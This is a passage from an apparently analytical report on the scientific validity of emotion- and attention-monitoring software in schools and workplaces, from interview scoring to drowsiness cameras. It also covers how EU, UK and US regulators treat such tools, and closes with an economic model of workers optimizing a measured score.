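Schools and companies often point to better results as proof that a system works. Lam told CNN that pupils who learned with 4 Little Trees did 10% better in exams. The personalized exercises could explain the whole difference, and so could stronger schools being more likely to buy the software. Pupils might also work harder because they know someone is watching, as the teacher in Jinhua thought. For any of these reasons, pupils could do better even if the software's guesses about emotion were random. To find out what the emotion reading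 adds, the company would have to give some pupils the same exercises with the camera switched off.

Alpha's results have the same problem. Its pupils do well on a national test of reading and mathematics. In Scientific American's *Alpha School wants AI to teach a billion kids. Should it?*, Andrew McEachin, who helped develop the test, says that the scores may reflect who attends and that nobody can credit them to a particular program. Alpha says it has hired leading learning scientists to assess its results, but Victor Lee, an education researcher at Stanford, told Serfaty and colleagues that Alpha refuses to allow independent research.

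Results in public schools have been much weaker. The Texas Tribune (2026), working with ProPublica, found that after one Texas charter school adopted Alpha's learning platform, the share of pupils working at grade level fell from 10% to zero, while the share who at least passed rose from 19% to 21%. A charter school affiliated with Alpha in Arizona predicted that 65% of its pupils would be proficient in English and 60% in mathematics, but preliminary scores put the shares at 28% and 10%. These figures count against Alpha's claims about its teaching, but they are no better as a test of the cameras, because a detector could correctly identify every distracted pupil in a school that teaches badly.

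To test the sensor itself, researchers must compare its output with what pupils were doing or feeling at the time, preferably before anyone uses the scores to reward or punish them. EmoSense, a system from Singapore's National Institute of Education, collects the data needed for this comparison. Pupils watch a video or read material on their own devices and report whether they feel, for instance, curious or confused, while software analyzes their faces. The system then combines their reports with the facial analysis and shows the teacher how many pupils feel each emotion. According to NTU Singapore's *Local AI Technology Makes Student Emotions Visible, Helping Teachers Refine Teaching Strategies* (2026), more than 50 pupils aged 10 to 15 had tried it outside school by June 2026. The researchers had scheduled a pilot in a secondary school science laboratory for July and expected wider use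 in schools within a year.

Combining face analysis with self-reports could hide how good the face analysis is, because the self-reports alone might produce a useful summary. The researchers could avoid this by predicting each pupil's self-report from the face alone. They would also need to consider who sees the self-reports, because they hope teachers will notice pupils who repeatedly report anxiety or frustration. A pupil who doesn't want the teacher's attention therefore has a reason to choose "curious" instead.

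## Emotion and attention monitoring at work

Employers use monitoring software to judge whether an applicant would do a job well, whether a call-center agent sounds tired, whether a cashier is friendly and whether a driver is falling asleep. The software's errors are much easier to detect in some of these judgments than in others.

| Where | What the software records | What it is meant to show | What could check it |
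|---|---|---|---|
| Video interview | Face, voice, words | Suitability for the job | Later performance, judged by someone who hasn't seen the score |
| Video meeting | Facial movements | Mood or interest | The person's own report at that moment |
| Call center | Pitch, pace and energy of the voice | Tiredness or warmth | A reaction-time test for tiredness, customers' ratings for warmth |
| Restaurant headset | Certain spoken phrases | Friendliness | Customers' ratings |
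| Delivery app | Speed, braking, cornering | Safe driving | Crashes per mile |
| Camera facing a driver | Eyelids and gaze | Drowsiness or distraction | Reaction time, lane drift, crashes |

Independent researchers have published checks of this kind mainly for the last row.

### Job interviews

HireVue, an American company, sells software for recorded video interviews. Some employers also bought automated assessments, which predicted how well each candidate would do the job. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, complained about the assessments to the Federal Trade Commission in 2019. According to EPIC's *In re HireVue*, the company said it collected "tens of thousands of data points" from each interview, including the candidate's emotions, and could assess "emotional intelligence" and "social aptitudes". Startup Daily's *Tech companies are claiming their AI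 software can recognise human emotions* (2024) gives examples of what the assessments considered, such as whether applicants expressed excitement.

In January 2021, HireVue announced that it had given up facial analysis, which it had already removed from new assessments early in 2020. EPIC (2021) quotes the company as saying that the technology "wasn't worth the concern". HireVue also said that software for analyzing language had improved so much that facial analysis no longer added significantly to the predictions.

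Facial analysis can add nothing to a prediction of job performance even if facial movements are related to performance. Suppose that performance correlates at 0.30 with a score based on a candidate's words and at 0.15 with a score based on the face, and that the two scores correlate at 0.50 with each other. The overlap alone would produce a correlation of 0.50 × 0.30, or 0.15, between the face score and performance. Adding the face score would therefore not improve the predictions of an employer who already has the word score.

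Lindsey Zuloaga, HireVue's chief data scientist, said in SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening* that facial movements had correlated with performance in some customer-facing jobs, where smiling might matter. This is plausible even if the software can't read emotions, since a smile could predict good service whatever the candidate felt. But if the measure of performance is a manager's rating, the manager may simply favor people who smile. The article also quotes a critic who said that nobody had independently validated facial analysis as a predictor of ability.

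HireVue announced the change together with the results of an outside audit by ORCAA, a consultancy founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers HireVue's ready-made assessments for graduates and others early in their careers. It concludes that the assessments worked as advertised "with regard to fairness and bias issues". This does not show that they predict who will be good at the job, because an assessment can treat every group alike and still predict nothing. Engler (2021) accused HireVue of being more interested in good press than in real scrutiny.

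About 20% of HireVue's customers used the predictions, and the rest had people watch the videos, according to Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021).

HireVue kept analyzing what candidates said and, according to Scientific American's *Your Boss Wants to Spy on Your Inner Feelings*, their tone of voice. Speech analysis has problems too. The American Civil Liberties Union has alleged that HireVue and the software company Intuit denied a promotion to a deaf employee, whose rejection email advised her to "practice active listening". Both companies dispute the claims, according to The Decoder's *Pseudoscientific emotion AI is invading the workplace, an Atlantic report shows*.

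Retorio, a company in Munich, infers job applicants' personalities from their faces, voices and words. Applicants record 60-second answers to two or three questions. The software rates them on five traits, including conscientiousness and agreeableness, and gives the recruiter a ranked list. Retorio trained it on interview videos that came with personality labels.

One of its clients, a technology company called Airtame, showed Scientific American a chart of several recent hires in sales. Those with higher scores for conscientiousness, agreeableness and openness were doing best. With so few people, such patterns easily arise by chance. If there were five hires, a trait unrelated to performance would still show a correlation with it stronger than 0.5, positive or negative, about 39% of the time. Among five such traits, about two would seem to matter. Airtame also had no way to know how the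 applicants it turned down would have done.

Imentiv, a start-up in Cupertino, California, now sells a similar service, offering to read job candidates' emotions from their facial expressions and tone of voice, according to The Irish Times. No independent validation of Retorio's or Imentiv's assessments of candidates seems to be public. Even an accurate reading of a candidate's emotions would be weak evidence of ability, because an interview can make a very capable person nervous.

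### Meetings and messages

MorphCast, the company behind the attention-rewarding owl, also sells software that analyzes faces in video meetings. Tech Brew's *Workplace surveillance gets an emotional upgrade* reports that it works as an extension to Zoom. Ellen Cushing, a writer for The Atlantic, tried the software on herself during a meeting with her boss. The Decoder reports that it rated her as generally amused, determined and interested, and occasionally impatient.

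That sounds right for a meeting with a boss, but it would also sound right for most other meetings. A proper test would compare the ratings with people's own reports at random moments, but nobody independent seems to have tested MorphCast's meeting software this way. The company has moved its headquarters from Florence to the San Francisco Bay Area in response to the European Union's restrictions on inferring emotions at work.

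Other products analyze what employees write. Aware, which connects to the messaging service Slack, monitors chats for "sentiment and toxicity", and Microsoft's Azure cloud service also offers sentiment analysis. These tools can at best identify the tone of a message, and even a colleague would not know from the tone alone whether the writer felt that way. A program that relies on individual words might also get the tone wrong, for example by counting the sarcastic "Great, another outage" as positive. There seem to be no public independent checks of Aware on real workplace chats.

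### Microsoft's withdrawal in 2022

Microsoft used to sell face-based emotion recognition through its Face API, one of the two services that Rhue tested on photographs of basketball players. In June 2022, Microsoft announced it would retire the feature. New customers lost access at once, and existing customers had a year to stop using it.

Natasha Crampton, who led responsible AI at the company, explained the decision in *Microsoft's framework for building AI systems responsibly* (2022). Experts inside and outside Microsoft had pointed out that scientists do not agree on a definition of "emotions". They had also warned that inferences about feelings from faces were hard to generalize across uses, regions and groups of people, and that this kind of analysis raised particular privacy concerns. Microsoft said separately that customers could misuse such features to stereotype people or unfairly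 deny them services.

The first two reasons concern validity, so better cameras or more labeled photographs would not resolve them. The reasons carry more weight because they came from a company that was giving up a product. But Microsoft did not publish a new accuracy test with the announcement, so the decision is better evidence of what its experts thought than of how often the software was wrong. Microsoft kept some facial analysis for Seeing AI, its app that describes the surroundings to blind people. The retirement did not cover sentiment analysis of text.

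### Patents and prototypes

Some much-discussed workplace systems are not in use. The Irish Times lists recent patent filings by Microsoft for recording body language and expressions in meetings, by Amazon for tracking emotions through the voice, and by Nvidia for inferring emotions from audio. Meta has patented a wearable device to analyze the wearer's emotions from voice and surroundings. Companies never commercialize most of their patents, so these filings show what the companies have considered but not whether it works.

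An executive at the office-rental company WeWork suggested using cameras and listening devices to track the mood in its buildings. WeWork developed a prototype, but it gave a high score to an uncomfortable smile. The company never introduced the system. Framery, which makes office furniture, has tested chairs with sensors for heart rate, breathing rate and nervousness, according to The Decoder. A chair could measure heart and breathing rates accurately and still be wrong about nervousness, since coffee and climbing stairs also raise the heart rate.

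In December 2024, the Australian company inTruth was planning to launch a wristband in 2025 that would track emotions from heart rate and other bodily signals. According to Startup Daily, its founder, Nicole Gibson, has said that employers could use it to monitor a team's "performance and energy", or to monitor mental health and predict problems such as post-traumatic stress disorder. Researchers could test whether the wristband predicts such disorders by following wearers for months and having clinicians who haven't seen the readings diagnose them, but no such study seems to have been published.

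### Voices in call centers

For years, the insurer MetLife has used software that monitors the energy, pace and tone of its call-center agents' speech. If an agent sounds tired, a picture of a coffee cup appears on the screen as a reminder to perk up.

Anyone with a recording can check the pace of speech by counting the words per minute, but tiredness has to be inferred. In the MuSE monologues that El-Tawil and colleagues studied, people who sounded energetic did not report feeling any more activated than people who sounded calm. Some agents have low, slow voices and would see the coffee cup even when well rested.

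The prompt may still be good advice if customers prefer agents who sound lively, whether or not the agents are tired. An employer could test this by switching the prompts on for randomly chosen calls and comparing customers' ratings. There seems to be no public, independent test of whether the system at MetLife detects tiredness or what effect it has on customers.

### Burger King's friendliness scores

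On February 26, 2026, Burger King's parent company said it was testing headsets with a voice assistant called Patty in 500 US restaurants. Patty runs on an OpenAI model, and most of what it does is unrelated to emotion. For example, it can explain how to make a menu item or warn that a drink machine is running low.

Durbin's *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets* (2026), written for the Associated Press, reports that the system can also track when workers say key words such as "welcome", "please" and "thank you" and share this with managers. Gizmodo's *Surveillance With a Smile* adds that managers can ask Patty for a friendliness score for a restaurant or a shift. Burger King had chosen the phrases after asking franchisees and customers how to measure friendliness. HCAMag's *Burger King tracks employee friendliness in new AI pilot* reports that the company was also "iterating" on tone,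 so in February tone was planned but not yet part of the score.

Burger King described this as coaching. It told the Associated Press that "it's not about scoring individuals or enforcing scripts" and that the key words were one of many signals. A spokesperson told The Guardian that the platform was not designed to track or evaluate employees saying specific words. That is hard to reconcile with a feature that detects specific words, although the company has said elsewhere that it tried pooled counts in only some of the pilot restaurants. Entrepreneur's *Fast Food Giant Is Using AI* also conflicts with the company's account, as it describes a score for each interaction.

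Pooling workers' scores does not always hide individual results. If one person takes every drive-through order between 2 and 6 p.m., the score for that shift is that person's score.

Reports also differ on the rollout, because Patty is part of a larger platform called BK Assistant. Gizmodo wrote that the platform would reach all 7,000 restaurants by the end of the year. Entrepreneur, which puts the number of US restaurants at about 6,600, reported that the company planned to offer the web and app version everywhere by the end of 2026, while the headsets were a pilot in 500 restaurants.

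In May, *Restaurant employees, meet your new AI coworker* (Tangalakis-Lippert, 2026) still described Patty as listening at "some" drive-throughs. Patty could compare restaurants' friendliness by registering when staff thanked customers. In July, Burger King introduced a "Your Way Champion", an employee whose job includes welcoming customers and fixing mistakes, according to MediaPost's *Burger King Launches Whopper Guarantee, Guest-Focused 'Champion' Role* (2026). In late November, *Fast Food Companies Are Turning Restaurants Into AI Surveillance Panopticons* (Wilkins, 2026) described Patty as in use, and QSR Web's *AI employee monitoring raises new questions, concerns* (2026) named Burger King among the chains using or testing AI to monitor staff. Neither article reported whether Burger King had added tone to what Patty monitors or expanded use of the headsets beyond the pilot.

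### What a count of "please" and "thank you" measures

A phrase count measures how often workers say certain phrases and how often the software recognizes them. Both are easy to check against a recording, but nobody can check a reading of amusement or determination that way.

Recognition errors could still make the comparison between restaurants unfair. Suppose workers at two restaurants thank customers in 90% of orders, but the software catches 95% of the thanks at one and 80% at the other, where the road is noisier or the workers have an accent the software recognizes less well. The restaurants would score about 86% and 72%, so a manager would see a gap of about 14 points even though workers at both thanked customers equally often.

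The phrases may not be a good measure of friendliness. A worker can say all the right words in a bored voice, or skip them while patiently helping a confused customer change an order. Asking customers what they value was still a sensible start, and a restaurant where nobody ever says "thank you" probably does have a problem. But the count is likely to be least useful among good restaurants, because once nearly every order includes a greeting and a thank-you, the score can't distinguish warm service from merely correct service.

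Burger King could test the score by asking a random sample of customers, right after they collect their food, how friendly the worker was. It would have to compare shifts within the same restaurant as well as different restaurants, because short queues could both make customers happier and give workers more time to be polite. The company has not published such a test, and there seems to be no independent one.

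Adding tone might bring the score closer to what customers notice. It would also make the score much harder to verify, because people can disagree about whether a "thank you" sounded warm but not about whether somebody said it. The errors that models made on dialects, described earlier, were in text, so a tone score would need its own test with workers who speak in different ways.

### Scoring how people drive

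*AI Is Monitoring and Scoring Fast-Food Workers' Every Move* (Waite, 2026) describes an app that scores Domino's delivery drivers, using technology from a company called Drivosity. Each trip gets 0 to 100 points for acceleration, braking, cornering and speed, and a leaderboard in the store shows the results. Corrin Kearney, who drives for a Domino's in North Texas, says drivers there have to stay above 85. Managers write up those who don't, and those drivers eventually lose access to the Domino's system.

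Drivosity doesn't claim that this app detects emotions. Even when the app records a hard stop correctly, the driver may not have been driving unsafely. Kearney says that drivers lose points for braking suddenly to avoid a collision, or for accelerating to merge onto a highway. Some hard braking comes from following too closely, so the score may well be related to safety on average. Drivosity could show this by comparing drivers' scores with their later crashes per mile on similar routes. No independent comparison seems to be public, and neither Drivosity nor Domino's responded to Waite's request for comment.

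### Eyelids and falling asleep

Cameras that watch for drowsiness have a much better scientific basis. The standard measure is PERCLOS, the percentage of time that a person's eyelids cover at least 80% of the pupils. If that happens for 9 seconds in a minute, PERCLOS is 15%. Normal blinking adds little. Fifteen blinks a minute that each cover the pupils for a tenth of a second add up to 1.5 seconds, or 2.5%. Sleepy people close their eyes more slowly and keep them closed for longer.

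Researchers can check this measure against people's reaction times rather than an opinion. In the psychomotor vigilance test, a person presses a button whenever a signal appears, at unpredictable intervals of 2 to 10 seconds. Rested people nearly always respond within half a second. Slower responses count as lapses, and they become much more frequent as people go without sleep.

Dinges, Mallis and colleagues (1998) made this comparison for the US Department of Transportation in *Evaluation of Techniques for Ocular Measurement as an Index of Fatigue*. They kept 14 volunteers awake for 42 hours and tested them repeatedly. PERCLOS followed the lapses more closely than the blink detectors, head-position sensor and brain-wave programs they also tried. However, trained people scored the eyelids from video, so the study validated the measure, but each camera system still needs to be tested against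 human scoring, including at night and through glasses.

A second standard is lane drift, or how much a vehicle wanders within its lane, which researchers record in a simulator or an instrumented truck. Sleepy drivers wander more, but so do drivers who are typing a message or steering against a crosswind, so lane drift is a better measure of danger than of sleepiness.

Crashes are the outcome that matters most. *The Impact of Driver Inattention on Near-Crash/Crash Risk* (Klauer, Dingus and colleagues, 2006) used video from 100 cars in ordinary use over about a year. Drivers who looked drowsy on the video had roughly four to six times the crash or near-crash risk of alert drivers. Most of these events were near-crashes, because crashes are too rare for even a large study to record many.

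### Fatigue warnings in trucks and mines

A device can measure drowsiness accurately without its warnings helping drivers. In *Assessment of a Drowsy-Driver Warning System for Heavy-Vehicle Drivers*, Blanco, Bocanegra and colleagues (2009) tested an early eyelid-based device with 102 truck drivers from three American fleets. Drivers who received its warnings were less drowsy than a control group, which is good evidence that the device was useful on real roads.

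Fitzharris, Liu and colleagues (2017) report larger effects in *The relative importance of real-time in-cab and external feedback in managing fatigue in real-world commercial transport operations*. They compared a camera that silently recorded signs of fatigue with one that also warned the driver. Warnings alone reduced fatigue events by 66%, and warnings combined with alerts to the employer reduced them by 95%. But the system that gave the warnings also counted the events, and one of the researchers worked for the company that makes it. To avoid a call from the office, drivers may have slept more or taken breaks, but they may also have learned to keep their eyes wide open while tired, which would lower the count without making them much safer.

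The mining evidence is weaker. Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity* reports that an Australian mining company found that headbands measuring brain waves helped cut fatigue-related accidents to almost zero. Sleepiness changes brain waves in well-known ways, so there is a firmer basis for using a headband to detect it than to score attention to a lesson. But this is the company's own result, apparently without a comparison group, and fatigue accidents are rare enough that the number could fall sharply by chance. If a mine averages two a year and buys headbands after a year with five, it has about a 41% chance of one accident or none in the next year even if the headbands do nothing.

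Monitoring working hours is not a substitute for measuring fatigue, because a driver can be within the legal limit and still be exhausted after a bad night. The same article describes a 2020 study in which electronically monitored truck drivers were less likely to exceed the legal limits on driving hours but more likely to crash.

### Why drowsiness is easier to test than mood

Researchers can make people sleepy and know that they have succeeded. Somebody who has been awake for 42 hours is sleepier than after a night's rest, even if they deny it, and the number of hours awake roughly indicates how sleepy they are. Researchers have no comparable procedure for irritation or enthusiasm, because the same insult can make one volunteer furious and another laugh.

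Sleepiness also has measurable effects, such as missed signals and slow braking. If a drowsiness detector rates people as alert just before they miss ten signals in a row, it is wrong. Friendliness has no comparable test, and a company that claims to detect boredom can always say that a bored employee performed well anyway.

Cameras that monitor drivers can detect closed eyes, which are dangerous in themselves at the wheel. A driver whose eyes stay closed for two seconds at 60 miles an hour travels about 176 feet without seeing the road, whether the cause is exhaustion or a speck of dust. A scowl is not dangerous in itself, so an employer who reacts to one is relying entirely on an inference about what the worker feels.

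Drowsiness detectors still make mistakes. A driver who looks down at the dashboard can appear to have closed eyes, sunglasses can hide the eyelids, and developers have to test their programs on people with naturally narrow eyes. False warnings can also outnumber correct ones because drowsiness is rare. Suppose a driver is drowsy in 20 of 1,000 minutes, and a camera flags 80% of the drowsy minutes and 2% of the others. The camera would give 16 correct warnings and about 20 false ones. That is tolerable for a beep that may prevent a fatal crash, but a manager who disciplined the driver over a single warning would be wrong more than half the time.

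### From drowsiness to distraction

Many cameras that watch for drowsiness also flag "distraction". There is good evidence that distraction matters when it means looking away from the road. Klauer and colleagues found that glances away totaling more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. Brief glances to check the surroundings, for example in a mirror, reduced the risk. A camera therefore needs to account for how long drivers look away and what they are looking at.

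The word "distraction" can suggest more than looking away from the road. Drivers' minds can wander while their eyes stay on the road, which is as hard to detect as it is in students. Drivers can also have good reasons for a long glance away, such as a cyclist coming up beside a truck at a junction, so an accurate measurement of three seconds looking away does not prove that the driver was careless.

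## How regulators have judged the evidence

Since February 2, 2025, European Union law has banned most software that infers the emotions of workers or students. The ban is part of the AI Act, which prohibits a few uses of AI and allows others, called high-risk, only if they meet requirements such as documentation and human oversight. Britain relies on data protection law instead. The United States has no national ban, but California passed one for employers in September 2026.

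### The European ban and its reasons

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act prohibits selling, introducing or using an AI system "to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and education institutions, unless the system is intended for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's 2021 draft did not contain the ban, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*.

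EU lawmakers explained their reasons in a recital, a passage that guides courts but creates no duties. In *Recital 44*, they expressed "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of emotion inference. The shortcomings they named were limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalizability. These correspond to three of the four criteria in the 2019 review by Barrett and colleagues.

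The psychologists applied the criteria to facial expressions, whereas the lawmakers applied them to AI systems, including those that use voices or brain signals. The lawmakers set no thresholds and left out the fourth criterion, validity, which a program cannot meet just by matching onlookers' labels.

The recital's second reason for the ban is the imbalance of power at work and in education. Article 5(1)(f) contains no accuracy threshold, so a company cannot avoid the ban by proving that its product works.

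### Where the Commission draws the line

The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (February 2025) apply the ban to concrete cases. They count job applicants as workers and applicants for admission as students. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's courts make the final decision on how to interpret the ban.

| Use | Position under the AI Act | Evidence for the inference |
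|---|---|---|
| Counting a TV presenter's smiles | Outside the ban | Anyone can check the count |
| Inferring from a missing smile that an employee is unhappy | Banned | Weak |
| Detecting a driver's fatigue | Outside the ban | Good for eyelid measures |
| Inferring emotion from the wording of a text | Outside the ban | Weak to moderate |
| Inferring a call-center agent's anger from the voice | Banned | Weak |
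| Inferring a caller's anger from the voice | Allowed, but high-risk | Weak |
| Tracking gaze during an online exam | Allowed, but high-risk | Fair for gaze, weak for cheating |
| Inferring students' attention with emotion recognition | Banned | Weak |

The smile examples fit the psychological evidence well. Software is allowed to record a visible movement but not to infer a feeling from it. However, a manager who receives only a count of smiles can still make the same doubtful inference.

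Fatigue falls outside the ban because the Act treats it as a physical state, like pain. The evidence supports this exclusion for cameras that track a driver's eyelids. But the exclusion applies however well or badly the software detects fatigue. A program that infers tiredness from a call-center agent's voice, like the one at MetLife, would apparently be excluded too, although no public test shows that it works.

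The Commission also limits the ban to inferences from biometric data, which in the Act include faces, voices, heartbeats and typing rhythm. An employer's software may therefore infer anger from the words an employee types but not from her typing rhythm. The evidence does not support such a sharp distinction. In the MuSE monologues, two transcript-based models matched speakers' own ratings of how pleasant they felt slightly better than the speech model did. An employer who uses text analysis to evaluate staff still faces the Act's separate high-risk rules for managing workers.

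Whether a call center may infer emotion from a voice depends on its power over the speaker. It may infer a caller's anger, for example to help the agent cope, but not the agent's, even if the software is equally accurate for both. It may use the software to train agents if the results do not reach human resources staff or affect promotion.

In the exam example, a university may use an eye tracker to check whether a candidate's gaze suggests hidden notes, but may not use it to infer that the candidate is anxious. A false accusation of cheating can do more harm than a false "anxious" label, so the boundary between permitted and banned uses does not depend on how much harm a mistake can do either.

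Attention is a harder case for the courts because it is not obviously an emotion. The Act's examples of emotions include happiness, shame and amusement, but not attention. Although the list is open-ended and the Commission wants a broad reading, a company selling an attention score based only on gaze could argue that it infers no emotion.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the ban covers intentions, such as an employee's plan to resign. The European Commission says it does. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* argues for a narrower reading, because Article 5(1)(f) names only emotions.

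### What counts as medical or safety

The Commission reads the exceptions narrowly. The medical exception covers the use of certified medical devices, and the safety exception covers protecting life and health, not preventing theft. Employers may not use emotion recognition to monitor general stress, and neither employers nor schools may use it to look for burnout or depression.

These systems may help autistic people, or make work and study more accessible to blind or deaf people. An employer may also measure stress or poor concentration where it creates a specific danger, such as when someone operates dangerous machinery. The employer may not reuse the data to judge performance. In each case, the employer should first look for a less intrusive method.

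These conditions concern purpose and necessity. The Commission suggests a written expert opinion as one safeguard, but the exceptions do not require a minimum level of accuracy.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission announced that enforcement of the Act's prohibitions would begin on August 2, 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The Commission's AI Office shares enforcement with national authorities and the EU's data protection supervisor.

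A reform package called the AI Omnibus postponed the rules for certain high-risk systems until December 2027. The delay covers emotion recognition aimed at customers, but not the ban on using it at work and in education. An amendment to Article 5 that took effect on December 2, 2026 added unrelated bans on sexual images made without consent and on child sexual abuse material (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

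Denmark's responsible agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, tells employers and schools in *Forbudt brug af AI* that AI cannot reliably infer people's emotions from data. In September 2026, it announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* that it had completed its first inspections for prohibited AI practices. Telemarketing was among the industries it inspected.

The most informative case so far is from Italy. PPC Land's *Italy warns AI startup* (2026) describes a data protection warning to Myndoor, a small company whose plug-in for Slack and Microsoft Teams infers stress from the wording of employees' messages. Employees chose whether to switch it on, and employers could see a weekly report of pooled results if at least ten people used it. One company had received one.

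The regulator found too little evidence of an actual violation and imposed no fine. But it warned that giving employers these reports would probably break data protection law, because employers might work out whose stress the figures reflected. For example, a report might show the number of users and their average score. If ten people averaged 4.0 and the average rose to 4.5 after an eleventh joined, the employer could calculate that the newcomer scored 9.5, if the others' scores had not changed.

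The regulator also cited the emotion ban in Article 5(1)(f), even though Myndoor analyzed text, which the Commission says the ban does not cover. The warning does not settle this conflict, since it rested mainly on data protection and on Italian rules against collecting information irrelevant to a person's work. As of early December 2026, no European regulator seems to have announced a fine under the ban.

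### Britain's warning

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, warned organizations in October 2022 about "immature" technologies for analyzing emotions. Stephen Bonner, then a deputy commissioner, said the technologies might not work yet, "or indeed ever". He said the office had not yet seen any emotion AI that satisfied data protection requirements.

This was a warning rather than a ban. An employer still needs a legal basis for collecting the data and must show that the monitoring is necessary and proportionate. The office's 2023 guidance on monitoring workers adds that consent is rarely a suitable basis, because workers may not feel free to refuse. Its 2024 guidance on biometric data mainly covers systems that identify people, so it helps employers less with claims about feelings.

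Evidence of accuracy matters more under this approach than under the EU's ban. A British employer could cite a good validation study to argue that monitoring is justified, though the study would not show that the monitoring is necessary.

### Claims and consent in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, seems most concerned about a lack of transparency and whether the technology is properly tested, according to The Irish Times. In a 2023 policy statement on biometric information, the agency warned companies against making unsupported claims about the accuracy of biometric technology, including claims based on tests that do not reflect real conditions. A company that tested its software on posed photographs and advertised those results as its accuracy in classrooms would be taking a legal risk.

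Disability law offers another way to challenge these tools. The Americans with Disabilities Act restricts hiring tests that screen out disabled people unless the tests are job-related and necessary. In 2022, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law gave the example of interview software that judges problem-solving from speech patterns and so scores people with speech impediments unfairly. The agency removed that guidance from its website in 2025, but the law still applies. The disputed complaint against HireVue and Intuit over a deaf employee's promotion relies partly on disability law.

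Race discrimination law can also apply when a hiring tool disproportionately rejects one racial group. In both kinds of case, applicants do not have to prove that the software misreads emotions in general. If they show that it screened them out unlawfully, the employer may have to defend the test as related to the job, which would require evidence that the test is valid.

Since 2020, Illinois has required employers to tell applicants when AI will analyze their video interviews, explain how it works and get their consent. The law does not ban emotion inference or require proof that it works.

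### California's ban for employers

California went further with AB 1883, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30, 2026. A broader bill from 2025, AB 1221, had not become law. The final text in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) bars employers from using AI surveillance tools to recognize, infer or predict an employee's emotional state, or to collect neural data. Each violation can cost up to $500. The law should take effect on January 1, 2027.

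The Commission reads the European ban as limited to biometric data. AB 1883 has no such limit, so it can cover inferences from chat messages. But it is narrower in whom it protects. It covers employees, so it seems to leave out job applicants, and it does not cover pupils.

The law does not define "emotional state". In *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026), Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls for the health care company Kaiser Permanente, says her hoarse voice has caused her trouble with software that scores her empathy. A court might have to decide whether such a score describes what a worker feels or only how she sounds to patients.

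The bill's wording on safety tools is also unclear. The April version allowed them only if they neither inferred emotions nor collected neural data, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1883 (Bryan)* (2026). The final text says that the ban does not prohibit tools used to ensure safety, "or otherwise" tools that do not do what the ban forbids. This could be read as either allowing or forbidding a mine to use headbands that detect fatigue from brain waves. These headbands have a firmer scientific basis than most emotion software.

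### Would better accuracy settle the argument?

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the practices in the April bill "scientifically questionable", and the unions behind the bill warned that biased software might label some ways of speaking as aggressive. Companies would answer this objection if they showed better accuracy on people like those they monitor, measured against good evidence of what those people felt. High average accuracy would not be enough, because the software could still misread people with hoarse voices.

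*Teaching without emotions*, a legal analysis of the European ban in schools, argues that even the most accurate systems would leave the imbalance of power between institutions and individuals in place. They could make it worse. An employee who is angry about a new schedule can currently keep that to herself, but with a perfect detector, her manager would know.

Accuracy also wouldn't make it easier for employees to refuse monitoring. If 28 of 30 employees agree to it, the manager may wonder what the other two are hiding. Keeping individual results from the employer would help more. The Commission takes this approach in its allowance for training at call centers, though an employee might still doubt that the results stay private.

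Business groups opposed the April version of AB 1883 partly because they feared losing tools that detect shouting, calls for help or unsafe driving. Most of these tools do not need to infer emotions. Software can detect a loud voice or closed eyes, and a person can then find out what is wrong, so a well-drafted ban could still allow such tools.

The accessibility argument is stronger because some tools have to interpret expressions. An autistic employee might want software that suggests what a colleague's expression means. The employee controls the tool and can ignore it, which reduces the power imbalance. However, the colleague may not want the software to analyze their face. Accuracy also matters a great deal, since a wrong label misleads the person the tool is supposed to help.

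Opponents of a ban can also argue that it halts the development of a technology that might improve. The AI Act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research, so researchers can still test emotion software on volunteers. But they would have trouble studying its everyday use in a European school, where teachers would act on the results.

Regulators could instead approve a product for a particular use once independent tests showed that it met a set standard. Unlike a complete ban, this would give companies a reason to validate their software. But testing at work would be difficult because employees may not report their feelings honestly there.

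## What tutors and managers optimize when the score becomes the target

When a manager hands out shifts or bonuses by a friendliness score, her staff have a reason to raise it, and the easiest way may have little to do with serving customers well. Developers create a similar problem when they train teaching software to raise an engagement score. An earlier validation study cannot rule out these problems, because it shows how people behaved when nothing depended on the score.

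### Work that the score misses

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) describes economists' standard model of this problem. An employer wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. The worker decides how much effort to put into each task. The employer pays a fixed wage and can add a reward for measured output. The reward encourages the worker to try harder, but it also draws effort away from the unmeasured tasks.

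One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which standardized tests measure poorly. Suppose that a test measures basic skills accurately and nothing measures higher-level thinking. In the model, the best reward for each unit of basic skills is then

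reward = B₁ − d × B₂

B₁ is the value of a little more work on basic skills, and B₂ is the value of a little more work on thinking. The term d is how much work on thinking the teacher drops for each extra unit of work on basic skills. If B₁ is 1, B₂ is 2 and d is 0.25, the best reward is 0.5. If d is 0.6, the result is −0.2, so the school should not reward test scores.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people enjoy working up to a point, so they do some work without any reward. Under this assumption, if the unmeasured part of a job is essential and effort on one part comes entirely at the expense of the other, the employer does best to pay a fixed wage, however accurately the other part can be measured. In their example, a homeowner can easily check whether a builder finishes a renovation on time, but has no good measure of the builder's courtesy or attention to detail.

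For an emotion score, suppose that a company's formula consists of 0.3 parts real work and 0.7 parts display, such as smiling and sounding cheerful. A worker has one unit of effort to divide between them:

| Effort on real work | Effort on display | Score | Real work done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 1 |
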